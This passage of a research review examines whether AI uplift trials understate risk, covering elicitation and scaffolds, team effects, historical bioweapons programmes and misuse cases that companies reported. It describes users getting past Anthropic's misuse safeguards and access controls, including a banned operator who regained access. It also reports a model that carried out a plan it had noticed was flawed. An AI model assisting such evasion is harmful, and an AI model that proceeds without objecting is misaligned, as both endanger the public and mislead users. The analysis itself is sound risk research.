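where *C* is the computing used to train the model, and *C*′ is the amount that would have produced the same score without the technique. For example, a small model called Toolformer, which could use a calculator and a search engine, outscored GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain on those benchmarks was at least 20.

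Most of the techniques in the review had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, although some techniques made each answer about a hundred times as expensive to produce.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains were limited to one kind of task. Developers now build several of these techniques, including web search and step-by-step reasoning, into their products, so even unprepared trial participants get them.

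METR (2024) compared the gain from the developer's further training with the gain outsiders could add. It tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as programming exercises and research questions. The raw model, in a simple scaffold, succeeded at 5% of them. A later version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, succeeded at 30% in the same kind of scaffold. METR then improved the prompts, added tools, and had a second model rate eight possible actions at every step. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

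The 8 points are the better guide to what a trial might miss, because participants receive the finished model and can improve results only in ways open to outsiders. METR said its estimates could be too high because it had picked tasks on which its agents sometimes succeeded, which tends to exaggerate differences. It said they could also be too low because it lacked full access to the model and left many obvious techniques untried. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so a group could spend time on preparation and get worse results.

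### Contests and concentrated tuning

Elicitation has made a larger difference in computer security. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, note that earlier researchers had reported success rates of up to 40% for GPT-4o on a hacking benchmark. Another team raised that to 92% by working on the agent for five weeks.

Petrov and Volkov, of the research organization Palisade, wanted to know whether a prize would persuade outsiders to do this work. In March 2025 they opened two hacking contests to AI agents, which competed against human teams. The first lasted 48 hours, with 20 challenges and $7,500 in prizes. The second began five days later and had 62 challenges. The table shows four of the agents whose preparation they describe.

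| Preparation | Solved in the first contest (of 20) | Solved in the second contest (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| A startup's own scaffold, about 500 hours of work | 19 | 20 |
| One person's changes to existing tools, 17 hours | 19 | did not enter |
| Palisade's off-the-shelf coding agent with a special prompt | 19 | 5 |
| Palisade's agent from earlier research | 14 | 2 |

In the first contest, 500 hours of preparation produced no better results than 17 hours or a good prompt. This was a ceiling effect, because a well-chosen existing tool could solve nearly every challenge. The agents' results differed more in the second contest. About two thirds of its challenges required an agent to work with other machines over a network, which Palisade had not designed its agents to do. Preparing for the right kind of task probably mattered more than the number of hours spent.

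The contests had no fixed baseline. Teams chose their own methods, and the startup's staff were specialists, so the difference between 20 and 5 does not isolate the effect of 500 hours of work. None of the nine security startups that Palisade invited took part, so better agents may have existed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made a cleaner comparison by keeping the model the same. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two weeks of concentrated work on an agent's scaffold (its instructions, tools and structure), which raised success on AISI's hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points over its previous best scaffold. To reach a 25% success rate, AISI's best scaffold needed about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimized one, so preparation can partly replace a larger token budget. The report is unclear about whether AISI measured the gain on the tasks it had used for tuning, which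 would inflate the result.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is a checklist meant to prevent mistakes such as tuning on the test, and it reports no gain of its own. Researchers who follow it set a suitable baseline, run a pilot, keep the tuning tasks separate from the test tasks, and record which techniques failed as well as which worked. AISI also uses elicitation to model attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing. On that view, two weeks of work by AISI's specialists indicates what a skilled group could get from a model, but not what a lone novice could.

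### Whether newer models need less preparation

There is a good argument that these gains should shrink as models improve, because a model that can plan its own work and notice its own mistakes has less need for software or a skilled user to do those things. Newer models also handle badly written prompts better, as the reanalysis of Active Site's transcripts found.

Results from software engineering mostly support this. AISI compared the best outside scaffolds with a minimal one on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. In late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%, but the gap has since narrowed. AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less, the benchmark has become too easy, or builders haven't yet caught up with the latest models. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, cites a deliberately minimal scaffold that solves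 about 74% of a checked subset of these problems with a recent model. The study offers the hypothesis that the first few tools make a big difference and later additions mainly improve safety and convenience.

METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex on its time-horizon tasks, and found that neither model did significantly better than in METR's general-purpose scaffolds. Many people had assumed the specialized products would do better, since companies had put so much work into them. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result. The comparison is a little unfair to both products, because people normally use them interactively and correct them along the way.

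METR compared scaffolds that were all reasonably good. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger differences between scaffolds on everyday research tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. Five models attempted 139 questions three times in each of three scaffolds. The first was a simple loop of reasoning and acting, the second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a full plan before starting. The table shows the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault.

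| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models, this held on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where Opus scored 56% in its worst scaffold and 84% in its best. Counting the spoiled runs as failures reduces that gap from 28 points to 14. The smallest gaps in the table may be due to chance, since the best of three noisy scores will always be somewhat above the worst.

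Much of the gap may be due to tools, because the simple loop had different ones from the other two scaffolds, including a different way of using the web. Those two scaffolds had identical tools and multiplied Opus's odds of success by about 3.3 and 3.6 relative to the simple loop, which suggests that their very different structures made little difference. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have made written plans more valuable than they would be in normal use. Whether tools or structure caused the gap hardly matters for a trial participant, because choosing the wrong tools is also a failure of preparation.

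A scaffold that helps one model can hurt another. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed leaderboard results for 18 models and found that switching scaffolds improved some models on Starace's benchmark and made others worse. Across all the benchmarks, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy at a given price than the choice of model. In the most extreme cases, a specialized scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. But builders had designed many of these scaffolds for the benchmark itself, so the advantage may disappear on other work. A group that had spent months tuning its setup might have to repeat some of that work after changing models.

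Trying several scaffolds can help too. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five scaffolds using GPT-4o on the same 300 programming problems. The best solved 147, but the five together solved 184, and only 52 were solved by all five. Some of the 37 extra solutions may come from having five attempts instead of one.

A group may not need much skill to do any of this, because AI can now do some of the preparation. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built scaffolds for weaker ones in 72 runs. The scaffolds produced large and reliable gains, especially when a more capable model built them and put more effort into it. The gains were smaller when the model using the scaffold was already strong, which further supports the argument that preparation matters less over time. But if a model can build in hours what once took a team of engineers weeks, novices could benefit from skilled preparation without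 having the skill.

### Whether people improve with months of use

Scaffolds can be tested on a fixed model, but it is much harder to measure whether people get better at using AI. In a week of Claude conversations from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than more recent users. Part of that gap came from the groups bringing different work to Claude, since it was about 3 points within the same narrowly defined task. It was about 4 points when Anthropic also controlled for the model, type of use and country.

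Self-selection can explain this gap. Early adopters may be more technical, and people who got little out of Claude may have stopped using it, as Anthropic acknowledges. To isolate learning, researchers would have to follow the same people over time. Newer models can't explain the gap, because both groups were using Claude in the same week and the last comparison controls for model choice. Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and its standard may be easier to meet than success in a laboratory experiment. Even if all 4 points came from learning, that would be a modest gain over six months or more, though people who had an account for that long didn't necessarily practise throughout.

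People who had used Claude for longer were also more likely to work through a task with it step by step, and less likely to hand over the whole task. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, novices who deferred more to the model tended to score better. These findings need not conflict, because going back and forth with a model mainly helps people who can recognize a bad answer.

In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, again randomly assigning each task to be done with or without AI. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more).

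The change among the returning developers looks like learning, but they also had newer tools, including agents that could do much of the work. Both estimates from the second trial are consistent with no effect, and the ten who came back may differ from those who didn't. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

Selection was an even bigger problem within the second trial. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others refused to take part. METR therefore thinks the real time savings were probably larger than it measured. An uplift trial that recruited experienced AI users could have the same problem, since those who gain the most from AI have the most to lose from being assigned to the control arm.

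Skill may differ widely even among colleagues. A separate analysis by METR (2026) used 5,305 transcripts of work that seven of its technical staff did with Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and the estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13. The staff did different work, and nobody timed the same tasks without AI, so an unknown part of this range reflects differences between the tasks rather than the people.

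People who use AI more don't necessarily use it better, either. The developers in METR's first trial were experienced programmers, yet AI slowed them down, and Active Site found no clear link between how much participants used the models and whether they succeeded. People can only improve if they find out which of their habits help. METR found that developers' estimates of how much time AI saves them can be quite unreliable, even though a programmer can often test the result within minutes. A novice in a laboratory waits longer for a result, and may still not know whether the model's advice caused a failure.

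## How teams compare with individuals, with and without AI

A person working alone has to know the subject and also how to get good answers from the model. A team needs only one member who is good at each. Suppose one novice in five is skilled at using models. A trial of individuals averages that person's results with those of four weaker users. A randomly chosen team of three has a 49% chance of including at least one skilled user, and a team of five has a 67% chance. But the team benefits only if the others listen to that person, and teams also lose time to meetings and misunderstandings. Psychologists had studied these gains and losses for decades before language models existed, mostly with puzzles.

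### When a group beats its best member

In an experiment that Marjorie Shaw published in 1932, people working alone solved puzzles in 5 of 63 attempts (8%), while groups of four succeeded in 8 of 15 (53%). It is tempting to conclude that discussion makes people think better. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, offered a simpler explanation. A group can solve a puzzle if just one member can solve it and the others recognize the answer. If each of *n* members has an independent chance *p* of solving it, the group's chance is

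P(group succeeds) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*,

which is also the formula for an AI agent's repeated attempts. With *p* at 8%, a group of four would succeed 28% of the time. Pooling alone would therefore account for a little under half of the gap that Shaw found. Shaw had only five groups, so some of the rest may be luck.

The formula gives a fairer test of teamwork than comparing a group with one average person. If a group of four does no better than the best of four people working alone, discussion hasn't improved the group's performance.

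Groups can also do worse than this benchmark. In *Group Process and Productivity*, Steiner (1972) called the gap between what a group achieves and what its members' abilities would allow *process loss*. It arises because members coordinate badly or try less hard. In the classic example, the engineer Max Ringelmann found that eight people pulling on a rope together pulled with only about half the total force they exerted individually.

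Some groups do beat their best member. In *Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems* (2006), Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues gave 760 students a code in which each of ten letters stood for a different digit. In each round, students could propose a sum in letters, see the answer in letters, and then guess at the code. Groups of three, four or five cracked it in fewer rounds than the best of the same number of individuals. Pairs only matched the better of two individuals, and groups of five did no better than groups of three.

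These problems suit groups because a member who has the right idea can prove it to the others. Without proof, the group may follow its most confident member instead of its most accurate one. A written laboratory plan is much harder to check than a code, so a team of novices might overrule the one member who is right.

How groups compare with individuals also depends on the complexity of the task. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task Complexity Moderates Group Synergy*, had 1,200 people assign imaginary students to rooms, subject to rules about who could live where. They made the task more complex by adding students, rooms and rules. After testing everyone alone, they randomly assigned people to work in groups of three or to keep working alone. On complex versions, the groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one. On simple versions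 they were neither, because process losses outweighed the gains from working together. The groups' solutions were better than those of most individuals but worse than those of the highest-scoring individuals.

A long laboratory project has many connected parts, so on this evidence a team should have an advantage. The participants, however, were strangers solving short puzzles. An organized group could choose its members and improve its division of labour over months, but it would also have more time to quarrel or settle on a bad plan.

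### A task with three parts

In a hypothetical project with three independent parts, a person has a 30% chance of completing each part without AI and a 40% chance with it. Someone working alone must complete all three, which happens 2.7% of the time without AI (0.3³) and 6.4% of the time with it (0.4³).

Suppose three people each attempt every part, and the group needs only one success per part. Without AI, the chance that at least one person completes a given part is 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%, so the group completes the project 28.4% of the time. With AI, it completes the project 48.2% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other group sizes.

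| People | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 6.4% | 2.4 | 4 points |
| 2 | 13.3% | 26.2% | 2.0 | 13 points |
| 3 | 28.4% | 48.2% | 1.7 | 20 points |
| 5 | 57.6% | 78.4% | 1.4 | 21 points |
| 10 | 91.8% | 98.2% | 1.1 | 6 points |

A trial of individuals would overstate the risk ratio for a group of three, but it would understate the absolute gain by a factor of about five and the final success rate by a factor of more than seven. A longer deadline changes the three measures in the same way. If attempts are independent, adding people is equivalent to adding time, because three people trying once have the same chance of success as one person trying three times. The team can finish sooner, however, which is an advantage when each attempt takes weeks.

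Most of the benefit in this example comes from combining partial successes. If the three people worked on separate copies of the project and shared nothing, the chance of at least one finishing would be only 7.9% without AI and 18.0% with it.

The need to coordinate reduces these figures. If it cut each person's chance of completing each part by a fifth, the group of three would complete the project 17.7% of the time without AI and 32.2% with it. The gain from AI would fall from 20 percentage points to about 15. Without AI, coordination would have to cut each person's chance from 30% to below about 17% before the three would do better by working alone on separate copies of the project.

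As with an agent's repeated attempts, the calculation assumes that failures are independent and that someone can tell which attempt worked. It also assumes that parts made by different people fit together.

### Pooling the results of the Active Site trial

Active Site's participants worked alone, but Hong and colleagues published enough counts to estimate the effect of pooling their work. The calculation uses the number of participants who succeeded at cloning (12 with AI, 14 without), at virus production (14 with AI, 9 without) and at both (4 with AI, 5 without). Cell culture doesn't need a separate count because virus production required it.

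If we draw three people at random from one arm, the chance that they completed all three core tasks between them is about 22% in either arm, compared with 5.2% for individuals with AI and 6.6% for individuals without it. Grouping participants in threes after the fact is therefore enough to raise the success rate three- to fourfold.

The difference between the arms almost disappears in this calculation. More people in the AI arm lacked only cloning, which another group member can supply. There were too few successes for this near-tie to be reliable. The increase in the final level is more reliable, because it appears in both arms and follows from how rarely one person succeeded at everything.

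Real groups could have done better or worse than this. A team could have shared its first successful cell culture and started virus production earlier, and members could have learned from each other's failed attempts. But three people would have had to agree on a plan, and a persuasive member could have talked the other two into a bad one.

### AI as a substitute for a teammate

*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment on what AI adds to individuals and teams, run with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. Participants worked for a day on real product problems from their own business units. The organizers randomly assigned each person to work alone or in a pair, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair combined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side, and they worked together by video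 call. People with AI received an hour's training and a list of recommended prompts.

Expert evaluators scored the quality of each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing how it was produced. The table shows how many standard deviations each average score was above that of people working alone without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 (baseline) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
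| Two people | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations means the average proposal from a person working alone with AI was better than about 64% of proposals from people working alone without it. For pairs without AI, the figure is about 60%.

AI raised the scores of people working alone by a statistically significant amount, but its effect on pairs could easily be due to chance. It added 0.15 to the scores of pairs, and the published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.4. The experiment had 115 pairs without AI and 126 with it, but it would have needed more than 700 in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

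If the benefits of a teammate and of AI had added up, pairs with AI would have scored about 0.62 above the baseline instead of 0.39. The natural explanation is that the two benefits overlap. Without AI, research and development staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI both produced more balanced proposals. The model seems to have supplied some of the knowledge that a colleague from the other group would have brought. The shortfall of 0.23 is uncertain, though, and the same standard errors are compatible with no overlap.

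With this kind of overlap, a solo trial would give a misleading estimate of what AI adds to a group. At Procter & Gamble, a trial with only individuals would have shown a gain of 0.37, more than twice the gain for pairs. But its estimate of the final level would have been nearly right, because individuals with AI scored almost as well as pairs with AI. In the three-part project, by contrast, a solo trial understated both the gain and the final level.

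The results differ because the extra people contribute different things. In the three-part project, they make extra attempts at laboratory work, which a chatbot can't do for them. At Procter & Gamble, the second person mainly contributed knowledge and ideas, some of which GPT-4 could supply. A group planning on paper may therefore resemble the Procter & Gamble pairs, while a group doing practical work may resemble the three-part project.

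A variation on the three-part project shows how AI can replace a colleague's knowledge while the group still gains. Suppose each of three specialists has a 60% chance of completing their own part and a 15% chance of completing each of the other two, and AI raises the 15% to 40% but doesn't help with their own speciality. A specialist working alone then has a 9.6% chance of completing the project, up sevenfold from 1.35%. The three specialists together go from 36% to 63%, a ratio of only 1.75 but a gain of 27 percentage points. A solo trial would therefore show a large relative gain but miss most of the additional successes among groups.

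#### The best proposals

Average quality may matter less than the chance of an exceptional result. Pairs with AI were significantly more likely than people working alone without it to produce a proposal in the top tenth. Part of that advantage follows from their higher average. If scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a level reached by 10% of people alone without AI would be reached by 15% of pairs without AI, 18% of individuals with AI and 19% of pairs with AI. On these assumptions, adding a second person to someone with AI raises the chance of reaching that level by only about one percentage point. A larger lead for pairs would mean that their scores were more spread out, or that they were better at recognizing their best ideas.

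*The Cybernetic Teammate* attributes AI's benefit mainly to better initial ideas, and finds that human judgement remained useful for choosing among them. When a team is trying to do something difficult, a model can give every member more ideas, but the team still has to pick one that works.

The pairs also scored well below Lorge and Solomon's benchmark. If two people work separately and submit the better of their proposals, its expected score is 0.56 standard deviations above a single person's, again assuming a bell curve. An actual pair without AI gained only 0.24. With AI, the better of two separate proposals would score about 0.94, compared with 0.39 for a pair. The true benefit of choosing would be smaller, because some of the spread in scores reflects disagreement among evaluators. Somebody would also have to know which proposal was better. Even so, a group might do better if its members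 worked separately with AI and compared results than if they shared one screen.

#### How far the experiment applies

The pairs did not choose to work together and had one day to do the task, so the result is weak evidence about established groups. GPT-4 was also much weaker than current models. A better model might replace more of what a teammate knows, or it might give a team more useful work to divide. The evaluators scored the proposals without finding out whether they would succeed.

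In an earlier version of the paper, which analysed 776 people, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) disclose that Procter & Gamble gave money to a Harvard institute between 2023 and 2025, and that one of them had been a paid consultant for the company. Four of them worked at the company. Random assignment and blind scoring limit how much these connections could have affected the results.

### RAND's trial of small groups in 2024

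Before the Procter & Gamble experiment, which concerned ordinary business, RAND had tried a team design on a security question, using models from 2023. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, describe teams of three that planned attacks in fictional scenarios. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. A team could put in up to 240 hours, compared with 156 for a participant in Active Site's trial.

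The main comparison involved 12 of the 15 teams. Four had only the internet, four also had a language model, and four also had a different one. Experts scored the plans for viability and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher. The plans in all three groups had serious flaws. The models kept their normal safeguards, so refusals may have held some teams back.

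Of the team exercises described here, only this one tested a security threat with a randomly assigned control arm, but its small size makes the result hard to use. With four teams in each arm, the true effect would have to be well over two standard deviations for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting an effect as large as the one for individuals at Procter & Gamble would require about 113 teams in each arm, or nearly 700 people in teams of three.

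The trial came closer to the conditions of a real group than most later trials did, because participants had weeks and could divide the work. Its results suggest that models from 2023 did not greatly improve what such teams could plan. They don't rule out a moderate benefit from those models, and today's models are far more capable.

### Teams with recent models

In June 2026, Anthropic asked whether a good model could make up for a team's lack of specialists. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes an exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with PhDs each had 16 hours to work with an expert in using language models. Three specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts in the relevant area, and the other three were general microbiologists.

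Two of the three generalist pairs outscored all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. This suggests that access to the model removed the advantage of specialist knowledge on this task. Among its human-run and automated tests of the model, Anthropic considers this result the strongest sign that the model might replace scarce expertise.

Six pairs are too few to establish whether specialist knowledge helps. If it made no difference, the two best pairs would both be generalists one time in five. But chance could also have hidden a real advantage for specialists. One excellent language-model expert could have mattered more than the biologist's background, and because each pair had only one such expert, the expert's contribution can't be separated from the biologist's.

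Every pair had the model, so the exercise also can't show how much the model helped. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. Two people working for 16 hours put in about four working days between them. The saving could be very large, but the estimate depends on the graders' guess about how long a team without AI would have taken. A control group without the model might have produced a cruder plan in the same 16 hours, which the graders could have compared directly with the other pairs' plans.

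#### The same task three months later

Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, using two specialist pairs and three generalist pairs. This time the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell which proposals came from specialists. The best generalist pair outscored one of the specialist pairs on every measure and received the highest score for innovation.

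Specialists still noticed a trade-off between parts of the plan that the model's output had not included. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, the company that ran the exercise, concluded that generalists with the model can close most of the expertise gap, while specialists keep a small advantage in spotting technical problems.

I would expect both results if the specialists' advantage were small compared with the differences between individual pairs.

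The two exercises used the same task, so they don't show whether generalists would do as well on another one. In the second exercise, seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion said they could not have completed the task without the model. They may be wrong, because they never tried it without the model, and the software developers METR studied misjudged how much time AI saved them even on work they did every day.

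#### Two new tasks in November

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from a later exercise with a different task, in which teams had 16 hours with Claude Mythos 5.2. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. A team of bacteriophage experts submitted the highest-rated report. No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so a team can win such a comparison with a plan that would probably fail.

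Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days without Claude Opus 5.5. Both estimates are far below the 72.5 days in the June exercise, although Mythos 5.2 is the newest of the three models. The tasks were different, so the estimates can't show whether models are saving teams more time.

Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Teams also reported trouble with the software and tools around the model. An organized group could fix some of those problems with more preparation, so the exercise may understate what the model could do for such a group.

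Mowshowitz agrees that the model stays below Anthropic's threshold for replacing scarce expertise, but doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden improvement. A team may eventually find a way around the models' typical failures, and could then do much better than the teams in a 16-hour exercise, even with the same model.

### When the whole team relies on one model

Anthropic also tested larger teams on a harmful scenario in June. Each of the five teams had a biologist with a PhD, a person with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. Anthropic reports that the teams rated the model's help as moderate to high for most of the work. All five teams made the same main choice, and outside reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic does not describe any comparison teams that worked without the model.

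The teams may have agreed because the choice was sensible, or because they had all consulted the same model. In the September tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 kept suggesting the same design however people prompted it. If that design is wrong, three people who each ask the model may all make the same mistake.

Suppose again that each person in the three-part project has a 30% chance at each part without AI and a 40% chance with it, but now the model misleads the whole team on one part in five, and everyone fails there. On the other parts, each person with AI succeeds half the time, so the average is still 40%. A person working alone with AI still completes the project 6.4% of the time. A team of three with AI completes it 34% of the time instead of 48%, so AI adds only 6 percentage points instead of 20.

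If the model misled the team on half the parts, and each person had an 80% chance on the rest, the individual average would again be 40%. The team's success rate would be 12%, compared with 28% without AI, even though the model would help every person working alone. A real team would probably not do this badly, because some members would stop trusting the model or consult other sources after a failure. But a solo trial would give the same result in all these cases, so it can't show whether a team's members would correct each other or repeat the same error.

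In Active Site's cloning task, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 people who reached the materials stage with AI had made a wrong selection. If they made different mistakes, a team could have tried several approaches and kept one that worked, but extra members would have helped much less if the models had led them to the same wrong selection. The published totals don't distinguish between these possibilities.

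A teammate who knows the subject can break this pattern by catching flaws in the model's plan. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes noticed a flaw in a plan and carried out the plan anyway, so a team can't rely on the model to object. Anthropic also says that getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes considerable expertise in both science and language models. The specialists who spotted the missing trade-off in September provided that kind of check. Three novices who all trust the same chatbot could do more work than one novice, but they might be no better at finding out that its plan was wrong.

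## How organized adversaries differ from trial participants

Anthropic's teams had 16 hours, a task someone else had designed and a ready-to-use model. Organized groups that have tried to build biological weapons worked for years, chose their own members and paid for their own laboratories. They also had to hide, and their leaders could drop or redirect the work at any time. Most achieved far less than one would expect given their resources.

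### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive known biological weapons programme outside any government. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, reconstructed the programme through interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, draws on it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, and millions of dollars to spend on unconventional weapons.

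The cult also had more expertise than the novices in most trials. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. But the programme head lacked practical experience with the kind of organism the cult chose.

As far as anyone knows, Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme harmed nobody. Bleek argues that solving the cult's first problem would not have been enough, because it faced several others. Suppose a project has five stages and a group has a 50% chance of completing each. The group would finish the project about 3% of the time. If an AI model made one stage certain to succeed, that figure would rise to only about 6%, but a trial of that stage alone would show success rising from 50% to 100%.

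The cult's work was also interrupted. In 1990 police arrested three leaders over a land purchase. The cult took this as a sign of a coming raid, dismantled its weapons facilities, and did not revive the biological work until 1992. Bleek attributes the revival mainly to the leader's whims and describes a group with a short attention span and little patience for technical problems. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* suggests that cults may be the organizations least suited to such work, because a paranoid and sometimes violent atmosphere damages scientific judgement.

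Bad management can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same leaders succeeded with a chemical weapon. The cult's 1995 nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000, and Fox News' *Study* reports that Danzig and colleagues considered persistence the key to making the agent. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig explained the difference at their study's launch by saying that biological work requires a "hands-on feel", while people with the right training in chemistry can rely more on written instructions.

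Bleek finds the Aum case reassuring because any group would face the same difficulties, but also worrying because Aum handled them badly and a later group might do better.

### State programmes

Governments had far more money and scientists, and they still struggled. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to bioweapons* that a programme can gather the necessary information and expertise and still fail, because success also depends on intangible factors. Her 2014 book of the same name compares Aum with four state programmes, partly through interviews with former weapons scientists. The table gives the book's figures.

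| Programme | Duration | Estimated spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | $35 billion | Weapons based on known agents; work on engineered ones stayed exploratory |
| United States | 27 years | $700 million | A small arsenal |
| Iraq | 20 years | More than $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective weapons |
| South Africa | 12 years | More than $30 million | Poisons for assassination only |
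| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | No working biological weapon |

The Soviet programme employed thousands of people at hundreds of sites, while Iraq's had about a hundred people. The two largest programmes achieved the most, so size and time helped. But the Soviet Union spent about 50 times as much as the United States, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers its results poor for the investment.

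*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of scholarly reviews of the book, picks out several of its explanations. The American programme was poorly coordinated, repeatedly reorganized and given low priority. In the Soviet Union, rigid planning and political interference led people to focus on following correct procedures, and even to fake results. Both countries suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites, because the documents did not capture much of the staff's know-how. Aum had the same trouble on a smaller scale when it moved from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons.

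In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, a team's knowledge is spread among its members. A covert programme has to limit who talks to whom, which keeps people from combining what they know. Process loss may therefore be larger in a secret weapons programme than among strangers solving puzzles in an experiment.

All five programmes began before language models existed, so they resemble a control arm that had years to work, with no AI arm to compare it to. Their results suggest that organized groups without AI don't necessarily catch up even when they have years. That leaves room for AI to make a large difference, but the results can't show whether it would.

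Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI does not overcome the knowledge barrier, because new tools create problems that require new expertise (summarized in George Mason University, 2024). Eden had already asked whether her book's argument would hold for newer biotechnology, and suggested checking which skills each tool still requires. The bad advice that held back novices in Active Site's trial fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view fairly well, though it came from older models. But a model might also weaken the barrier in a way that trials of individuals can't detect, by doing the work of some colleagues so that fewer people need to know the secret.

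### Organized misuse reported by AI companies

AI companies can see some of what real groups do with their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A cell in northern Yemen that was developing guided weapons ran one of them. It used Claude in place of human software engineers, with one copy of the model writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

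The cell test-fired a rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, its members were asking Claude why. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all, and the company has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. But they had already built simulation software that runs without Claude, so they kept some of the benefit after Anthropic banned their accounts. An uplift trial that counts successes at a deadline does not measure the value of a tool that would help with the next attempt.

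Anthropic says the groups in its weapons-development cases already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. They were closer to specialist teams using AI than to novices.

The report's five biology cases involve working scientists, some of them in state-supported programmes. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate, since the same work can lead to a vaccine or a more dangerous pathogen.

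The scientists' gains from Claude varied. One exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks, but safeguards on the stronger models confined this work to weaker ones, and Anthropic estimates that the help was limited and mostly clerical. Another user produced a complete grant application with Claude Opus 5 in about an hour. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concludes that state-linked researchers doing work with possible military uses routinely evade its access controls. One operator regained access within days of being banned. Anthropic does not conclude that Claude has brought a biological attack closer.

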